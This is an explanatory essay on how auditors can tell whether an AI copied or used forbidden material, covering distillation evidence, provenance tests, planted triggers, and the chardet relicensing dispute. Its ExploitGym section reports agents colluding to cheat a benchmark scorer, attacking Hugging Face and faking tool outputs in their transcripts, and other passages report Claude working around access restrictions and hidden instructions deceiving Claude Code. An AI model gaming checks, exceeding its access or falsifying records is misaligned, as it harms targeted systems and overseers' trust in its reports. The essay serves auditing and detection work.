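*Just Ask* (2026) reports that 11 of 41 models said that another company had made them. This identity leakage can suggest copying, since a student model could have learned the claim from a teacher model's answers.

*Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation* (Lee, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) used a program that kept rewriting prompts to make models contradict their own identity. DeepSeek-V3 claimed to be another known model in 25% of attempts. The figure fell to 7% under a stricter score that excluded prompts containing names and other identity keywords, so many of the original claims may have come from the prompts.

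The rate also depends on how the developer trained the model after pretraining. The base version of Qwen2.5-72B made false claims in 21% of attempts, while the version trained to follow instructions made none. That extra training probably taught the model its own name without removing everything it had learned from other models, so the absence of false claims is weak evidence against distillation.

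Lee and colleagues treat a high leakage rate as a sign of distillation, but their other measure, similarity to GPT-4o's answers, sometimes gives a different result. Llama 3.1 70B had the highest leakage of the base models they list, at 29%. But its instruction-following version gave answers less similar to GPT-4o's than any other model they compared.

A model could also learn to introduce itself as ChatGPT from web pages that quote chatbots. *STEMMA* (2026) found that models that misidentified themselves mostly claimed to come from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. Those companies would have attractive models to copy, but their names are also common in writing about chatbots, so the pattern doesn't favour either explanation.

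### Tests of a model's ancestry

Other tests check whether one model was built from another, with a false-positive rate set in advance. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) describes one that checks whether two models' outputs are more similar than would be expected from unrelated models. An auditor who sets the significance level at 1% accepts a 1% risk that chance differences in the sample will produce a false alarm. But the paper acknowledges that independently developed models can be very similar. Asking the models more questions can make the auditor more certain that they are similar, but it doesn't show why.

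*Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) starts by assuming that all candidate ancestors are equally distant from the tested model, then looks for one that is unusually close. But unrelated models won't all be equally distant. One may share more training data with the tested model than the others do, and with enough samples the test would detect that difference too.

Parikh (2026), in *Forty Questions*, used forty one-word answers to prompts such as "Name a sound" to identify which of 94 models had written them, with 92.5% accuracy. Palmyra X5, which the company Writer sells as its own model, and Alibaba's Qwen3 235B were each other's closest match. Writer hasn't named a base model for Palmyra X5. Parikh says the match shows that the models answer alike but doesn't prove that one derives from the other. Even if it did, the answers wouldn't show whether a model was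 built on Qwen's weights or trained on Qwen's outputs.

A teacher model's developer can get better evidence by marking the model's reasoning before anyone copies it. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (Ma, Yeoh and colleagues, 2026) describes rewriting the reasoning so that a student trained on it learns to associate a chosen trigger with a chosen response. The developer later gives the trigger to a suspected student. The paper reports essentially no false alarms. Like a canary, the mark shows that the student was exposed to the text, but not whether the student's developer bought the text, scraped it or found it in a public collection.

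### Copying that leaves no shared wording

A model can pass on a trait to another model through text unrelated to that trait. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) told a model to love owls, had it generate sequences of numbers, and filtered out everything except the numbers. They then trained a copy of the original model on these sequences. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% before training. A search for shared phrases could not have found the preference for owls in the training data, because the data contained only numbers.

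Hidden transfer usually disappeared when the teacher and student had different base models. Cloud and colleagues prove that if the teacher and student start with the same weights, a small enough training step on the teacher's output can't move the student away from the teacher, whatever the output is about. This makes hidden transfer a bigger concern within one family of models than between models that different companies train from scratch.

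People can recognise some copying that software misses, because an idea can be copied in completely different words. Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, asked 13 experts to look for the sources of 50 AI-written research proposals and papers. The experts judged that 24% paraphrased existing work or borrowed from it significantly. In the clearest cases, each step of the proposed method corresponded to a step in an earlier paper. Automated plagiarism detectors did poorly at finding such copying.

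The 24% figure measures how often experts judged an idea to resemble earlier work, and the model may have produced some of those ideas without drawing on the earlier paper. Experts who search for a source are also more likely to find one than reviewers who are asked whether a proposal seems new. A fair comparison would have the experts check human proposals too, without telling them which were which.

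### The accusation against six Chinese companies

In September 2026, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI publicly accused six companies of distilling American models without permission. Their advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies say these companies took billions of tokens from models including Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, probably with the Chinese government's awareness. They also say Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi-K3.

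The agencies' case against DeepSeek and Moonshot lists models, dates and skills, but it reproduces no account records and compares no texts. Other details suggest that the agencies relied on access records. The agencies describe proxy services, shared subscriptions and automatic switching between routes when a provider blocked one. They also say that MiniMax used hidden instructions to convince Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, that it was a MiniMax product, which nobody could learn by comparing two models' answers. Anthropic had likewise relied on network addresses and account data when it accused three of the companies earlier in the year.

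Without the records, outsiders can't resolve apparent mistakes. According to the agencies, DeepSeek distilled a list of models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. The list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025, after the stated period and months after R1's release in early 2025. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models, but the stated period would still be wrong.

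The comparison by Panfilov and colleagues doesn't settle the claim about Kimi-K3 either. They compared Kimi-K3 with Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and neither is among the models that the agencies say Moonshot used.

DeepSeek had already answered a similar accusation in 2025, during the journal *Nature*'s review of its paper on R1. The company said that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning from OpenAI's models, but acknowledged that the web pages used to train the underlying base model included text written by AI. Reuters (2026), in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, reported that Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique in talks with the United States in July, two months before the advisory.

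The officials' answer is about whether distillation is acceptable, so it leaves open whether the six companies did what the agencies allege. DeepSeek's answer addresses the facts, and it would also explain some resemblance between R1 and OpenAI's models. Records showing that DeepSeek's accounts made large numbers of requests for reasoning, and that this reasoning was in R1's training data, would be much stronger evidence against the company than more similarities in wording.

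## Logs and interventions as evidence of use during a task

Access records are also better evidence than wording of what an AI used during a single task. An agent, meaning a model that works through many steps with software tools, usually leaves a transcript of its searches, commands and opened files, their results, and often the model's reasoning. Two agents can submit identical answers after taking different steps, and only the transcripts will show those steps.

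### What the transcripts of OpenAI's agents showed

In July 2026 OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking tasks. To pass, an agent had to break into a program through one specified weakness and retrieve a piece of data, called a "flag", as proof. Many of the tasks could not be solved that way. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated began exchanging messages about how to cheat, and about 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research then examined about 1,300 transcripts at OpenAI's offices and published their findings in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

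Within hours, the agents found a way to produce flags without completing the tasks. One agent later retrieved its real flag and confirmed that it matched the flag produced this way. A correct flag therefore could not establish how an agent had obtained it, but the transcripts showed which agents had seen a flag produced by the forbidden method.

The agents believed that the scorer would check where the flag first appeared in each transcript and disqualify any agent that had not obtained it as intended. They called agents that had already seen a forbidden flag "poisoned", and sometimes warned new agents not to look at theirs. As METR understands it, OpenAI's scorer made no such check, so it would have accepted the forbidden flags.

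The reasoning also gave evidence of why the agents broke into a site holding benchmark data. According to METR, they mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. Someone who knew only about the break-in might assume that they wanted the answers. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a short summary by the investigator from Redwood, does list solutions to particular tasks among their other reasons.

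Records matter in less dramatic cases too. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) includes cases in which Claude worked around a restriction to reach data that required an access token or a fee. IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) describes some of this data as public. If the same data were available elsewhere, an answer containing it would look the same whether or not Claude had obtained it legitimately. Anthropic withheld many details to protect the organisations involved, so outsiders can't judge how clear its records were.

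### Missing and false records

A transcript that shows no forbidden access is good evidence that none occurred only if the transcript is nearly complete. To check how much was missing, the METR team took 100 random messages that agents had sent each other and looked for the action that wrote each one. They estimated that they had a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the main message board. If a log would record a forbidden access 90% of the time, a clean log has a likelihood ratio of 0.1, which would reduce a 50% probability of forbidden access to about 9%. This calculation assumes that gaps occur at random, but a log that an agent has interfered with is more likely to be missing the steps an auditor wants to see.

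METR found that in at least 96 transcripts, or more than 7%, agents had made a tool appear to return something it hadn't. In one, a command that should have printed "REAL" appeared to print "SPOOFTEST". All the falsifications METR found were small, obvious tests like this one, but subtle ones would be harder to find. An auditor should therefore compare a transcript with records the agent can't alter, such as those kept by the server that supplied a file.

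Even complete records are hard to search. Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the METR team had AI agents read them. These agents made mistakes that the team took some time to notice, and a search for falsified records missed an agent that had falsified some.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a similar problem in a search for cases in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. A scan of about 141,000 transcripts found three incidents but left out a batch containing a fourth. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, using an initial filter to pick out 9.2 million for Claude to review. This search found the same four incidents and no others as severe. Finding the known incidents again is a useful check, but a search that catches only half of such incidents would still find all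 four about 6% of the time.

A log can't show whether an AI agent used what it opened. The agent may open an answer key, ignore it and solve the problem itself. To find out, an auditor can change the material available to the agent and see whether its answer changes.

### Adding a hint and watching the answer

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) asked models multiple-choice questions, once without a hint and once with a hint that pointed to a particular answer. If a model chose A without the hint and C with a hint for C, the hint had probably changed its answer. The researchers then checked whether the model's reasoning mentioned the hint.

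Models sometimes change their answers at random, so the researchers corrected for this. Suppose that on 100 four-option questions a model switches from its original answer to the hinted one 30 times and to one of the other two options four times. Random switches should be spread evenly across the options, so about two of the 30 would have happened without the hint. The hint caused the other 28 or so.

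Across six kinds of hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of the cases where it had used one, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 39%. One kind is especially close to forbidden information: the prompt told the model that it had gained unauthorised access to a system, then gave the answer. When they used these hints, Claude mentioned them 41% of the time and R1 19%.

Reasoning that doesn't mention a forbidden source is therefore weak evidence that the model didn't use it. If we assume that a model never claims to have used a hint it ignored, the lack of a mention has a likelihood ratio of 0.59 for Claude and 0.81 for R1, which would lower a 50% probability of use to only 37% and 45%, respectively.

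Both models date from early 2025, and the figures may differ for newer ones. The agents in OpenAI's July 2026 tests often discussed cheating openly in their reasoning. METR isn't sure why, but suggests that OpenAI's policy of trying not to train on models' reasoning may have left the agents unconcerned about who reads it. Their reasoning doesn't show how often they used forbidden material without mentioning it, and nobody reran the tasks with that material removed to find out.

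Anthropic ran an intervention on Claude Mythos 5, a 2026 model. In the four incidents described above, Claude had been told that it was in a simulation. Researchers edited a transcript to make it clearer that the systems were real. Anthropic reports that the model still took offensive actions, though it acknowledged a greater possibility of real harm. This suggests that the model didn't act only because it believed the targets were simulated. But the model may not have believed the systems were real even after the edit, so its unchanged behaviour is weaker evidence than a change would have been.

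### Blocking a source

An auditor can check logs to see whether an AI reached forbidden information, then block the source to test whether access to it helped. In *Search-Time Data Contamination*, Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025) examined logs of what AI search agents retrieved while answering questions from three benchmarks. For about 3% of the questions, the agents had found copies of the benchmark with answers on Hugging Face. When the researchers blocked the site, accuracy on those questions fell by about 15%.

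The agents may have used the leaked answers in more than 15% of those cases. An agent can copy an answer that it could also have worked out, and blocking the source then wouldn't change the result. Removing a file also doesn't remove what a model learned in training. If an AI still produces a secret after losing access to the document, it may have memorized a copy, found another one or guessed.

The auditor should repeat the task many times with and without the source, because one changed answer could be due to chance. Replacing a forbidden file with a harmless one of similar length is better than deleting it, since an agent may behave differently simply because a file is missing.

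### A deliberate error in an answer key

Altering the forbidden material can reveal use that removing it would miss. Suppose a test asks how many handshakes take place if 24 people each shake hands once with everyone else. The correct answer is 24 × 23 / 2, or 276. An auditor who suspects that an agent is reading the answer key replaces the answer there with a wrong one.

In this hypothetical example, an agent without the key answers 276 in 95% of attempts, 552 in 4% because it forgets to divide by two, and 281 in about 0.1%. An agent that reads the key always copies a correct answer, but notices and corrects a wrong one 20% of the time. The last column assumes that 1% of agents read the key.

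| Answer in the key | Agents with the key that give it | Agents without the key that give it | Likelihood ratio | Probability of use after a match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 276 (correct) | 100% | 95% | 1.05 | 1% |
| 552 (a common mistake) | 80% | 4% | 20 | 17% |
| 281 (an unlikely mistake) | 80% | 0.1% | 800 | 89% |

A correct answer that matches the key is weak evidence that an agent used the key, because the agent can reach it by doing the arithmetic. If the auditor plants the wrong answer 281 in the key and the agent gives 281, the agent most likely used the key, because nothing in the question leads to that number. The auditor should plant an error that people and models rarely make, and should first try the question on agents without the key. Finding such an error is harder in a multiple-choice test with four options, because there are only three wrong answers and one of them may be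 popular.

Planting errors in several of the key's answers can provide much stronger evidence if the auditor picks the errors at random, so that making one doesn't lead to making another. An agent that matches two such errors, each with a likelihood ratio of 800, has almost certainly seen the key or a copy of it. A matching error also shows that the agent gave the key's answer as its own, whereas a random planted string shows only exposure.

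The method misses agents that check the key and correct the altered answers. It can also flag an agent that never opened the key but found the altered answers posted online. The auditor has to keep the altered key away from the real scorer, which would otherwise mark correct answers wrong.

### The chardet dispute

A match with an altered key suggests use. A dispute in 2026 raised the opposite question of whether a lack of matching shows that an AI did not use a source. It concerned chardet, a Python library that detects a text's character encoding. Mark Pilgrim released it in 2006 under the LGPL, a "copyleft" licence that requires modified versions to keep the same terms. On 2 March 2026 its long-time maintainer, Dan Blanchard, released version 7.0.0 under the much less restrictive MIT licence. chardet's *Changelog* (2026) calls this version a "ground-up" rewrite. Blanchard had used Claude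 to write it in five days.

Pilgrim objected that Blanchard had no right to change the licence. He argued that it didn't matter whether this was a complete rewrite, because the maintainers had had "ample exposure" to the original (Corbet, 2026, *The relicensing of chardet*). They had not used a clean room, in which one team describes what a program does and another team, which has never seen the code, writes a new version.

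Blanchard admitted he had not kept the two roles fully separate, but said measurement showed the result was independent. He used JPlag, a plagiarism detector that compares the structure of programs and ignores variable names and layout. It found an average similarity of 0.04% between versions 6.0.0 and 7.0.0, and a maximum of 1.30%. The only three matching passages were a block of import statements, some routine command-line code, and a list of language codes that resembled an unrelated list of settings.

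The average similarity means very little here. Version 6.0.0 had about 293,000 lines, most of them generated automatically, while version 7.0.0 had about 4,000. In Blanchard's own table, 6.0.0 had an average similarity of only 3.30% to the version before it, although he considers it a derivative because its detection code carried over unchanged. The maximum similarity, which was 80% for that pair and 1.30% for version 7.0.0, is therefore the figure that matters.

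Corbet argues against relying on even that figure. If a language model translated chardet into the programming language Lisp, the similarity would be low, but most people would agree that the translation was derived from the original. Blanchard replies that he changed the design as well as the wording. The old program ran many detectors side by side and chose the result with the highest confidence, while the new one passes the text through twelve stages in order. He adds that encoding detectors developed separately by Google and for Firefox use the same core techniques as version 7.0.0.

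### What a low score is worth

In *A Low Similarity Score Does Not Show Independence after Source-Conditioned Repository Rewriting*, Moumoula, Nikiema and colleagues (2026) tested how often a rewrite scores low on similarity when the AI can see the original. Coding agents produced 69 rewrites of six copyleft Python projects. For 54 of these, three agents each rewrote every project three times, with instructions to redesign it from the ground up.

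Of the 54 rewrites, 42 (78%) had an average JPlag similarity below 25%, and six (11%) were below 5%. Even if every independent program scored below 25%, such a score would be at most about 1.3 times as likely for an independent program as for a rewrite. It would lower a 50% probability that the AI had used the original to 44% at the lowest. A score below 5% could be up to nine times as likely for an independent program, but only if independent programs for the same task always scored that low.

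The score also depends heavily on luck. Differences between repeated attempts with the same set-up accounted for 61% of the variation in similarity, compared with 14% for the choice of project and less than 1% for the choice of agent. In seven of the 18 combinations of project and agent, some of the three attempts scored above 25% and others below. Someone who wanted a low score could keep trying until they got one. If each attempt had a one in nine chance of scoring below 5%, ten attempts would produce at least one such score about 69% of the time.

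Moumoula and colleagues also looked for traces of the original that might survive a redesign. The rewrites kept 54% of the outside software libraries used by the originals, 44 percentage points more than unrelated projects shared with them. But when the researchers wrote their own version of each project without the original at hand, those versions often shared as many libraries with it. The AUC for telling rewrites from independent versions was 0.45, where 0.5 is guessing. Projects can share libraries without copying because they do the same job. For example, any program that translates PDFs needs a library for reading them. The researchers had only one independent version per project, so they could have missed a modest difference.

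The study draws no conclusion about chardet, and its conditions were less favourable to independence because its agents had the whole original in their workspace, whereas Claude started with an empty one. The 1.30% score would be easier to interpret if we knew how similar the old chardet is to other Python encoding detectors.

### What Claude saw while rewriting chardet

Blanchard provided more useful evidence when he published the transcripts. *Can coding agents relicense open source through a “clean room” implementation* (Willison, 2026) quotes his first reply to Pilgrim, in which he said he had started with no access to the old source code. Willison noticed that, according to the project's plan, Claude had consulted one of the old files. Blanchard's later log confirms this and lists several other occasions when Claude did so.

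On the first day, Claude's helper agents tried to explore the old code and Blanchard blocked them. He then told Claude to consult three old files, which he says were almost entirely his own work. The largest exposure came two days later, when helper agents read a 567-line file containing parts of the old design on their own initiative. No similarity score could show that this reading didn't influence the first version of the new detection code, but the timing does, because that code was already finished.

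The log also shows that some of version 7.0.0 came from the old code. Claude took its classification of encodings by era from one old file and its mapping of encodings to languages from another. Blanchard argues that this was his own work and that some of the shared material consists of facts about encodings. This defence concerns what he was allowed to reuse, and it could be right even though the material came from the old version.

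Lawyers who have commented mostly favour him. Richard Fontana, who helped write the current version of the LGPL, said that nobody had identified any protected material surviving in version 7.0.0. Meeker, in *The Chardet Controversy*, thinks this is probably the right analysis under copyright law, where access alone is not enough to prove infringement. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) is more critical. It describes AI as a machine for laundering copyleft code, and notes that the dispute had not reached a court.

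A log of the rewrite can't show how much Claude drew on its training. Claude could describe the old program's design in detail without looking anything up, although it made mistakes and invented names for parts that had none. Blanchard had told it not to use the old code, but a model can't easily set aside what is in its weights. The direct test would be to give the same instructions to an equally capable model that had never trained on chardet. Such a model would be very hard to find, because the library is twenty years old and has 130 million downloads a month.
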